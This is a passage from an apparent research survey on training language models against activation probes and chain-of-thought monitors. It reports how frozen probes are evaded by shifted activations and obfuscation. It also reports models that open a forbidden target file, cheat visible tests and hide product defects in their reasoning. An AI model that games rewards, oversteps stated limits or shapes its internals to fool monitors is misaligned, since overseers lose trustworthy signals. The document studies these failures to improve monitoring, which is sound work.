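| Steps without heads | Designated words, RECAP (AUROC) | Designated words, control (AUROC) | Word eight tokens back, RECAP (accuracy) | Word eight tokens back, control (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
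| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The probes were new each time, so the content itself had become harder to decode. Readability fell just as fast on fresh text of the kind the model had trained on before, so a change of subject matter did not cause the drop. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of the gain, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for the designated words and an accuracy of 0.89 for the earlier word. A company that adds readability supervision early and then fine-tunes its model without it could lose most of the effect.

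The most serious limitation for safety is that decodable content may not affect behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activation at the reading point, the model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003. The heads train the model to keep a readable copy of a fact, but the model can still use another copy elsewhere. If the two differed, a probe would report the copy that the model doesn't use. RECAP also requires training the model, so it can't be used when the weights must stay fixed, and nobody has tested it on anything larger than Pythia-160M. Many of the results come from a single seed.

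### Training a model to lie detectably

RECAP's targets are simple facts with exact answers. Deception is closer to what developers want to monitor, but labelled examples of it come from a few artificial scenarios. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes an attempt to train Llama 3.1 8B so that its lies are easier to detect from its internal states. "The most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training a model against the tools that inspect it.

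The experiment began with a linear probe for deception, fitted to role-playing situations in which the model had an incentive to lie. The probe worked well on new role-play examples and on statements the model made when told to be honest or dishonest. It did reasonably well on a different set of prompts encouraging lies but failed on a scenario about insider trading. LoRA training on the same role-play examples then changed the model to lower the probe's classification error. The loss included a KL anchor because in earlier attempts without one, the model soon stopped producing coherent text.

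Detection improved on role-play examples that neither the probe nor the model had trained on, but it got worse on deception that arose in other ways. So the model had learned to mark something common to lies in role-play and missing or weaker in other lies, rather than just memorising its training examples. This feature might be a real aspect of deception or an accident of the dataset, and the experimenter put the odds at 5 to 1 in favour of an accident.

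LoRA's rank, the width of its two thin matrices, controls how many parameters training can adjust. The first run used a rank of 64, which let training adjust many parameters for such a small dataset. In a follow-up, a rank of about 32 was the best compromise because it kept the improvement on role-play and reduced the damage elsewhere. Detection on the other scenarios never quite returned to its level before the training.

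The test followed one probe and one model, so it does not show that deception in the other scenarios became undecodable. A probe refitted on those scenarios might still have found it. The result is still discouraging for a deployed monitor, because the monitor got worse on the cases left out of training, and a validation set drawn from the training scenario would have shown only the improvement. With RECAP, by contrast, undesignated words on Pythia-160M stayed about as readable as before.

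### Predicting further ahead

Some training objectives may make information readable without naming it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state, in addition to the next token. The aim is for the model to form a belief state, a summary b of the history that is as useful for predicting the future as the history itself:

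E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | history]

for every bounded function f of the future tokens.

An experiment with small transformers tested whether training a model to predict further ahead makes its internal states easier to monitor. The models moved around a grid and received only the adjacent walls and their own moves as input, so they had to work out their position step by step. A linear probe for the exact position scored about 0.71 on the activations of a model trained only to predict the next token, and about 0.95 on those of models trained to predict further ahead.

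A plausible explanation is that many positions allow the same next observation, so a model can often predict the next token correctly from only a rough estimate of the position. Predicting several steps ahead requires a more precise estimate. A strong nonlinear probe could not recover the position from the ordinary model either, which suggests that the new objective added information instead of only rearranging it. The gap grew with models four times as large, because the position became harder to read linearly from the ordinary model.

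Next-latent prediction did only as well as two objectives that predict several future tokens. Its more compact representations did not make the monitor more robust or reduce the resources it needed. The benefit disappears when the current input already shows the variable, since any model can then get it from the input.

This experiment does not show whether training can make concealed goals readable. A model that navigates a grid needs to know its position to predict what comes next, so the objective rewards it for tracking that position accurately. But a goal that a model hides from its overseers may leave little trace in the text the model learns to predict, in which case the objective does not reward the model for representing the goal readably. The probe also needs labelled examples, and a simulated grid supplies exact labels for position, while a hidden goal comes without labels.

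### Building legible units into the network

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, changes the parts of the network that a reader would examine. In an ordinary transformer, an internal unit can take a wide range of values with no fixed meaning. Oskin computes two sets of values between 0 and 1,

A = σ(W_a x), B = σ(W_b x)

and combines them entry by entry into A × B and A × (1 − B). A unit of the A × B kind is active when both features are present, and a unit of the other kind when A is present and B is absent. The values that attention passes between tokens have the same form.

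For these units to be readable, their values should lie near 0 or 1. Oskin therefore adds a penalty of v(1 − v) on each value v, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the unit's mean value. Take a unit that gives 0.6 on half the tokens and 0.4 on the rest. Its penalty is 0.24. Training can remove the penalty by pushing the 0.6 up to 1 and the 0.4 down to 0, which creates a clear detector. Pushing both values down to 0 removes it equally well, but the unit then ignores its input.

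In practice, most units became constant. Only 2% of the feed-forward units ended up both decisive and responsive to the input, and the model's predictions got much worse. RECAP's plain loss on 512 words had a similar flaw, because a constant answer nearly satisfied it. Oskin's remedy is a second penalty, max(0, 1 − variance/0.003), on units that vary too little. A detector that is fully active on only 1% of tokens has a variance of about 0.0099, so the penalty is zero for features this rare.

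This raised the legible share of feed-forward units to 25%. When each unit could also learn its own mixture of the new operation and an ordinary one, the share reached 78%, and half of the attention values were legible too. The model predicted text about as well as a conventional one. These percentages depend on a sharp cutoff and can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints, so Oskin reports them only at the end of training.

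A unit may detect something clearly and still have no meaning that people can name. Only 39% of the feed-forward units pushed the output towards a recognisable category of words, or 65% with a learned correction for how each layer encodes its output. Single units detected simple features, such as line breaks, almost perfectly. Abstract features, such as the boundary between two clauses, were spread over many units, especially in deeper layers. Concepts like deception are also abstract, so they might remain hard for a safety monitor to read.

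Another penalty, on correlations between units, made concepts easier to edit. The median number of units that had to be altered to change a concept fell from 562 to one. But the share of legible units also fell, to 62%, so making a network easier to edit does not necessarily make it easier to read. All these results come from single runs of models with 125 million parameters. The experiments measured legibility and editing but did not include a monitor for misbehaviour.

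### Concept layers and sparse networks

Other designs differ in whether they fix the meanings of a model's internal states in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, contrasts concept bottlenecks, which force a model to use human-defined concepts, with designs that only restrict the model's structure, for instance by making it sparse.

A concept bottleneck addresses RECAP's problem of content that the model stores but does not use. The network first predicts a list of concepts and then computes its output from that list, so the values a monitor reads also affect the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. An automatic annotator labelled more than a trillion tokens of text using a set of over 33,000 concepts. A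 layer just before the output expresses the score of each possible token as an exact sum of contributions, many from named concepts.

No list of concepts covers everything in language, so part of the prediction still passes through unnamed channels. A monitor that watches only the named concepts would miss that part. Madsen and colleagues found that with larger training runs, more of the prediction passed through the concepts and the models predicted the concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It is the largest model in this group of experiments, and its results suggest that readability need not decline with scale. The readability measures cover how well the concepts explain ordinary predictions, but not how often a monitor would detect unwanted behaviour.

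Some methods constrain a model's structure and leave researchers to work out what its parts mean. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, forces most of a network's weights to be zero. The circuits (sets of connected parts) that perform particular tasks are about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. Such models are very inefficient to train and run and, according to the paper, are unlikely ever to match frontier systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has a language model propose a description of each weight. *TopK Language Models* (2025) makes the activations sparse instead, and finds neurons tied to concepts such as "work" while keeping performance comparable. Smaller circuits and clearer neurons could make a monitor easier to build, but these findings do not show that the monitor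 would detect more.

### Training the written reasoning instead

Studies of chains of thought have more directly measured how easily models can be monitored. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made reasoning easier to monitor for some training data but not in general, so ordinary training for better answers is not a dependable way to improve monitoring.

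In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) add something to a prompt, such as a hint or an incentive to deceive, and train the model to state in its reasoning how the addition affected its answer. Two of their three methods train the model to imitate a copy of itself that has extra instructions to explain this influence. The third uses reinforcement learning with another model as judge.

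Measuring the result is difficult because the model might have given the same answer without the addition. Suppose the addition is an incentive, the model gives the deceptive answer 80% of the time with it and 20% without it, and a monitor flags 60% of the deceptive answers given with the incentive. At least three quarters of those answers then depend on the incentive. The monitor's detection rate for these dependent answers is between 47% and 80%, depending on which answers it flagged. Fu and colleagues compute a score from each end of this range. Across 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, the score based on the upper end rose in all 27 and the score based on the lower end rose in 26.

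In the deception tasks, the reinforcement learning reward gives 4 points to a deceptive answer whose reasoning openly admits the motive and 0 to an honest answer with no sign of the motive. Training can therefore make a model more transparent but less honest, so a developer would have to measure its behaviour separately, as they would with readability supervision of activations.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train a model without labels or a monitor. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. A chain gets a reward when it makes its own answer more likely than the other chains do. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the only other chain, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats. The reward is zero if both chains make the answer equally likely.

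This objective could produce private codes too, since a meaningless phrase would earn the reward if the model learned to link it to one answer. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes in how likely each answer is after a given chain of thought. They used a recipe from earlier work to train a model to hide product defects and disguise this in its reasoning, then applied their method to it. Denials of the defects fell from 56% to 25% of the relevant cases. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%.

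They also used a linear probe on the activation at the end of a partly finished chain of thought to predict whether the eventual answer would be safe. The table gives the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe answers.

| Benchmark | Probe before training | Probe after training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 71.4% | 80.2% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
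| StrongREJECT | 74.1% | 77.1% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 68.5% | 73.6% | 21.9% | 22.8% |

On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the model also became safer, so the probe may have improved partly because it was judging different answers. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, but the probe still improved by 5 points. Making the text more informative also made the model's internal state easier to read, even though the training did not reward readable activations.

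## Experiments that penalise a model through its probe

A probe penalty is meant to train a model to behave better, which readability supervision does not do. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests such a penalty with the probe as the only source of information about what the model should stop doing. Part of this work appeared earlier at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, as *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026). In both versions, the outcome depends mainly on whether the probe keeps changing along with the model.

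### The training procedure

Libon and colleagues needed models that misbehave. For harmfulness they chose Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the refusal behaviour. For honesty they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B as released.

They fitted the first harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled answers. Every token received the label of its whole answer. Training then repeated four steps:

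1. The current model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores every token of those answers at layer 19, which gives the hinge penalty, max(0, 1 + z).
3. The gradient of the average penalty, plus the KL anchor, updates the model's LoRA weights.
4. The probe either stays as it was or learns from the changed model.

On-policy answers, which the current model writes, keep the penalty focused on what the model would write now, whereas a fixed set of texts would gradually stop representing its output. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 updates. The honesty runs lasted 30 updates and applied the penalty at 16 layers at once.

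The team compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe keeps its original weights. A continuously updated probe trains further from its current weights after each model update. A retrained probe is trained from scratch each time. Neither updating nor retraining needs new labels.

Replacing the hinge with cross-entropy, which never quite stops pushing a score down, made almost no difference.

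To measure harmfulness separately from the probe, they used the scoring method that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model judges whether an answer refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A willing answer with ratings of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does gibberish, which is neither specific nor convincing. A low score therefore means that the answer would not help someone cause harm, but the model may not have declined the request.

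### How a frozen probe stops flagging harm

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The two-dimensional example from the first section shows how this can happen. The original probe computes h₁ − h₂ − 1.5. Suppose training adds the vector (0, 3) to every activation, harmful or harmless.

| Texts | Activations before | Original probe | Activations after | Original probe | Refitted probe |
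|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4) | −1.5 | (0, 3), (2, 5), (4, 7) | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | (3, 0), (5, 2), (7, 4) | 1.5 | (3, 3), (5, 5), (7, 7) | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty on each harmful text drops from 2.5 to zero, although the texts have not changed. The original probe no longer flags anything. A refitted probe computes h₁ − h₂ + 1.5 and separates the two groups as well as the original probe once did.

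Libon and colleagues observed this kind of shift. The frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless answers until the harmful average crossed the threshold. The two groups remained separable throughout.

A uniform shift breaks only the probe's threshold, which a developer could repair by changing b. In the example, the original probe still ranks every harmful text above every harmless one, so its AUROC remains 1.0. Real models change in more complicated ways. When Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, which no uniform shift could cause.

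A penalty can also be near zero because the probe is read at the wrong position. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming tasks where it could cheat by passing the visible test without solving the problem. They penalised it through a frozen probe that had detected cheating with an AUROC of 0.775 at the end of the model's code. But during training, the software read the probe at a later position, after an added question about whether the model had been truthful. The score there was about a billionth from the first recorded step, so the model had almost no penalty to evade. In all three runs, it ended up cheating on 95% to 97% of the tasks. Developers can catch this mistake before training by checking that the penalty is well above zero on known bad examples.

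### What changes when the probe is updated

Refitting the probe removes the benefit of shifting the activations. In the example, the refitted probe again gives the harmful texts a score of 1.5, so the penalty returns to 2.5. To keep the penalty low, the model has to make harmful and harmless text hard to tell apart at that layer, or write text that the current probe classifies as harmless. As the updated probes followed the model, their weight vectors ended up as much as 90 degrees from where they began.

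The table gives harmfulness scores on 40 prompts from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. The team had used other prompts to select each model version, choosing the least harmful one that kept at least 95% of the starting model's performance on general benchmarks.

| Probe used in training | Treatment of the probe | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.73 | 0.76 |
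| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe | Updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe | Retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | Frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | Updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | Retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 |

For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. The gap between frozen probes and the other two treatments is large in every case, but smaller differences are less certain. The Llama model trained with one updated probe scored 0.22 in this evaluation and 0.35 in another on the same 40 prompts, so the table isn't enough to tell whether updating or retraining works better.

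The honesty results use *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It gives a model a reason to say something false, then uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and the honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model could raise its score by becoming vague.

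Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 before training. Training raised the score to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes, and 0.75 with 16 linear probes. Libon and colleagues found no sign that vague or broken answers explained the gain. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained model replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

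These scores come from 100 prompts, so each has a standard error of almost 0.05. The team also used those same prompts to pick the best version of each model, which makes the scores somewhat too high. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.47 to 0.70 or more, but it could explain the ranking of the three types of probe.

### Whether the concepts stay readable

After training the models with updated probes, the team fitted new linear probes to each one and reported the AUROC from the best layer. For harmfulness, it was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two starting models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Models trained against frozen probes also scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, so new probes could still detect the concept when the frozen ones missed it. The main exception was the retrained treatment, which made harmfulness harder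 to detect in some later layers.

New probes also distinguished harmful from harmless requests in an independent dataset, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 before training and 0.93 to 0.99 after. On MASK, though, a probe fitted to other examples of lying reached only 0.73 on the original Qwen3-14B and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained versions. The deception probe was therefore a useful training signal even though it detected the behaviour only moderately well.

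The AUROC figures for harmfulness come from answers in the BeaverTails dataset, which the trained model read but did not write. The figures show that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers the model still writes itself. Those answers are now rare and may be unusual.

In one example, a trained Llama model answered a request about bombs with a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores in that recipe to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable. The example also suggests that the probe may partly respond to vocabulary, so a deployed monitor could raise false alarms on harmless text.

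### What the models write instead of refusing

In the selected versions of the trained models, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts. Many answers redirected the request to something harmless. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that in cooking a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers only appeared to comply, such as a program whose crucial lines were placeholders. A large share of the rest, particularly from Mistral, was disrupted text, such as endlessly repeated phrases.

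The loss explains much of this. It rewards any text whose activations the probe classifies as harmless, which can include a fajita recipe or a string of repeated words, and it provides no examples of a good refusal. The starting models also had little or no tendency to refuse that training could strengthen.

The harmfulness score does not distinguish these outcomes, because redirection, empty compliance and gibberish can all score close to zero. The low numbers in the table therefore show that the models stopped giving useful harmful answers, but a developer who wanted clear refusals would need to train them further. The models did not become overcautious in these runs. They fully or partly refused at most 6% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

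### Why several probes might help

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) is the source of the idea of using several probes at once. Each linear probe splits the space of activations in two, and the region that every probe classifies as safe is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, with one side for each probe. Libon and colleagues fit such a set of probes so that every probe classifies harmless tokens as safe and at least one probe flags each harmful token. Different probes can therefore catch different harmful tokens.

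Chen and colleagues found that different probes came to detect different kinds of harm, even though they were trained without the category labels (*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, 2026). A model trained against such a set of probes can't lower the whole penalty by changing how it represents one kind of harm.

The total penalty is also the sum of the penalties from each probe. Suppose two probes give a token scores of 1.5 and −0.5. Only the first probe flags the token, but the second still adds to the penalty because its score is above −1, so the total is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. Adding probes can therefore strengthen the penalty relative to the KL anchor, which might explain part of the improvement.

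The evidence that the number of probes matters is mixed. With continuous updating, a set of 16 probes did better than a single probe for harmfulness on both models and for honesty. Better initial detection does not explain the difference, because the single probe and the set detected harm about equally well on the starting models. With retraining from scratch, the single probe did better on Llama, scoring 0.10 against the set's 0.22. When the team varied the number of nonlinear probes on Mistral from 1 to 64, the tradeoffs between harmfulness and general ability largely overlapped, and only 64 probes did slightly better. Keeping the probe up to date had a much larger and more consistent effect than adding probes.

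### What the attack tests leave open

The team also tried two standard ways of extracting harmful answers. One adds a computer-optimised string to the request, and the other supplies the start of the model's answer. The Llama model trained with 16 updated probes scored 0.07 under both. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.10 under the first and 0.59 under the second.

These attacks were not designed to counter the probe training. The strings were optimised to elicit a generic, cooperative opening sentence, which works against models that rely mainly on refusal. A model that opens cooperatively and then continues with a recipe is protected against that goal, but an attacker who knew about the probe training could choose a different one. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful behaviour can coexist with activations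 that a monitor passes. Libon and colleagues therefore treat their tests as a proof of concept and do not claim that the models are secure.

The same caution applies to an attempt to delete the refusal behaviour from the trained models. Harmfulness scores changed by only −0.03 to +0.07 for the models trained with updated probes, while the ordinary Llama model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The trained models hardly ever refuse, so deleting refusals has little effect on them.

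A much gentler intervention, fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, did undo the training in all four of the trained Llama models the team tested. The harmfulness score of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama model's score barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. A possible reason, which the team did not test, is that the probe training consists of a small LoRA correction to a model that would otherwise help with anything, so further training easily overrides it. This matters more to developers than the unusual attacks because fine-tuning on harmless data is routine.

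### One probe as a penalty and as a labeller

An earlier study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), compared two uses of the same kind of probe. It used Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters and no safety training. The model responded to toxic comments from an online forum, and a separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. Each probe was trained on 500 examples and read the average activation over a response at layer 20.

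The first method used the probe as a differentiable penalty. The model learned to predict the text of 10,000 toxic comments, with the loss

prediction loss + λ × probe's probability of toxicity

and the probe stayed frozen. This might suit a developer who wants a model to learn facts from unfiltered text without picking up its tone. But the text in each batch is fixed, so the penalty can fall only through changes in the activations. The prediction loss meanwhile rewards the model for learning to write toxic comments.

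In the second method, the probe only labelled examples. The model wrote five responses to each comment, and the one with the lowest probe score became the chosen response and the one with the highest became the rejected one. The model then learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−ln σ(β [ln(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole response, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β was 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves the probability of the rejected one, the bracket equals ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.626. The probe's score does not appear in the formula, so no gradient passes through the probe.

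As a baseline for DPO, Wehner and Fritz used the text classifier to choose the preference pairs. They tested detection with the probes used in training, with probes fitted before training but not used in it, and with probes retrained on the final model.

| Method | Toxic responses | Training probes (AUROC) | Held-out probes (AUROC) | Retrained probes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
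| Text prediction, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Text prediction, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The starting model produced toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. DPO lowered this under all three kinds of labelling. With the penalty, toxicity still rose, but slightly less than it did without it. The difference was 3 points, or three of the 100 responses tested. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, averaging them gave 36% toxicity at λ = 1 and 38% at λ = 1,000. A stronger penalty from frozen probes did not reliably improve behaviour, which fits the results of Libon and colleagues.

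The penalty did little damage to the training probes. With one probe, AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942. Wehner and Fritz believe training pushed all the scores down while mostly preserving their order, as in the uniform-shift example. Every result comes from a single random seed, and they describe the measurements as noisy.

### Why preference training preserved detection

Surprisingly, probes worked better after DPO with probe labels than after DPO with the text classifier's labels. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer responses according to a probe's scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. The text classifier's labels would not have this effect, because they do not depend on the model's activations.

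If this is right, preference training with labels from a text judge should damage detection elsewhere too. Fel and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3 8B without refusals, with pairs chosen by a judge that read only the text. After training, the original harmfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.86 on Mistral and 0.87 on Llama, compared with 0.87 before. Preserving detection therefore did not require probe labels. The test is imperfect because it uses a different concept, larger models and only one seed.

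The low figures for the text classifier may be weak evidence about the model's activations. The held-out probes reached 0.866, so toxicity was linearly decodable at least that well. A retrained linear probe with enough suitable data should have matched them, but it reached only 0.770. Training had roughly halved the number of toxic responses, so the retrained probe may have had too few to learn from.

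The classifier that selected the baseline's training pairs also labelled responses as toxic or not in the evaluation. Training against it could have removed the responses it most clearly classed as toxic and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to classify. The AUROC would then fall even if the model represented toxicity exactly as before. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same 1,000 labelled answers through the models before and after training.

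A simpler explanation for the preserved detection is that DPO sends no gradient through the probe, whoever supplies the labels, so the loss does not directly reward a lower probe score for the same response. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) gives a similar theoretical argument for reinforcement learning, where a detector's penalty encourages changes in the text but does not itself encourage changes in the activations behind it. That argument does not automatically apply to DPO, which is a different algorithm, but this explanation accounts for both the results of Fel and colleagues and the high AUROC after training with probe labels.

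## Experiments that use a probe's score as a reward

Preference training with probe labels uses only the ranking of a few answers, whereas reinforcement learning can use the probe's scores. The model writes several answers, the probe's score raises or lowers the reward for each one, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If no gradient passes through the probe, the loss doesn't directly reward the model for changing its activations while producing the same text.

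### A forbidden file in a numbers game

Fel and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, using a version of the numbers game Countdown. The model reads some numbers from a file and has to combine them arithmetically to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. A second file contains the exact target, but the prompt forbids the model to open it. The model can succeed without opening that file because the target is always the lowest number in the interval, but the prompt does not mention this rule.

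A solution found at the nth attempt earns

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and a failure earns 0. Peeking at the file and learning the rule can both earn the full reward of 1, so the task reward does not favour honesty.

The team trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates a group of answers to the same problem, here 32, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. From each reward they subtracted a penalty based on a direction v at layer 19. For answer i, they took the highest score Mᵢ that any token had along v and compared it with the rest of the group:

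sᵢ = (Mᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λsᵢ

The weight λ was at most 0.4. At λ = 0.4, in a group where half the answers peek and have s = 1 and the other half have s = −1, an honest success on the first attempt earns a reward of 1.4. A peek that succeeds on the first attempt earns 0.6, which is still more than the 0.4 for an honest failure.

The penalty's weight shrinks when the rewards in a group vary less than they did at the start of training, and it is zero when they are all equal. If every answer in a group involves peeking and succeeds, there is no penalty, so the method has to work before peeking becomes dominant.

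The team obtained v either by fitting a probe to the moments when the starting model opened a permitted or a forbidden file, or by taking the difference of means between honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. They also compared three ways of scoring answers. The first computed the score on the model being trained and used it only as a reward, while the second also let gradients pass through the score. The third used a frozen reader, an unchanged copy of the larger model Qwen3.6-35B with its own version of v.

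Ordinary GRPO raised the share of answers that involved peeking from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and the share of problems solved honestly fell to zero. Adding a penalty along a random direction made no difference. All the probe-based methods almost eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and the share of problems solved honestly reached 0.96 to 0.98 by the end. These figures are averages over three runs.

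A simpler remedy was to discard, before each update, every answer in which the model peeked. This worked in only one run out of three, probably because a discarded answer has no effect on the update, so peeking is neither rewarded nor penalized.

The effects of the training carried over to a chess task the models had never trained on. Each of the 512 puzzles came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The starting model peeked at this file in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with a probe-based penalty peeked in at most 0.4%. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when the score came from the model itself, and 71% when it came from the frozen reader.

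### What the original probe could still detect

To test the probes, Fel and colleagues ran the same answers, written by the starting model, through each trained model, so only a change in the activations could change the scores. In the model trained for 150 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.87 to 0.90 in the other trained models. Refitted linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every model.

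Peeking almost disappeared under all three scoring methods, so a developer looking only at behaviour could not have told which model's monitor had stopped working.

Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so a uniform shift in the scores could explain part of the fall. But the direction that best detected peeking also changed. In the model trained with gradients through the probe, the refitted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original one, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 in the other models.

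### Harmfulness with and without the direct gradient

Countdown still has a task reward that defines success. In their next experiment, Fel and colleagues made the internal score the entire reward, using the models, data and KL anchor of Libon and colleagues. The score measured how far each activation lay along a difference of means between harmful and safe answers. The cost of the token at position t was

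Gₜ = zₜ + γzₜ₊₁ + γ²zₜ₊₂ + …

where z is the harmfulness score and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and only the third token of an answer scores above zero, with a score of 2, the first three tokens cost 0.5, 1 and 2. Training therefore also discourages the words that lead up to harmful content. Short horizons worked best. The median harmfulness of the selected models was 0.02 to 0.07 when the cost reached back 1 to 10 tokens, and 0.09 to 0.19 when it reached back about 100.

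The table gives harmfulness scores on ClearHarm, which the team did not use to select models, and the AUROC of the original probe.

| Training signal | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B without refusals | Original probe, Mistral | Original probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DPO with a text judge | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
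| Updated probe, with gradients through it | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means as reward, read on the trained model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Difference of means as reward, read on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The rewards reduced harmful answers more than the probe penalty did and preserved the original probe, but the models refused harmless requests more often. Each setting had only one run.

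The table compares a penalty that used a probe with rewards that used a difference of means, so it changes two things at once. The choice of direction affected behaviour. With a frozen reader and a compliant opening supplied, harmfulness was 0.02 to 0.04 when the reward used the difference of means and 0.31 to 0.44 when it used fitted probes.

To isolate the effect of the gradient, the team trained for 50 updates with the same probe, either passing gradients through it or using its score as a reward. With gradients, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the team kept updating the probe used in training. With the reward, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Updating the probe improved the model's behaviour, as Libon and colleagues had found, but did not preserve the original probe's AUROC.

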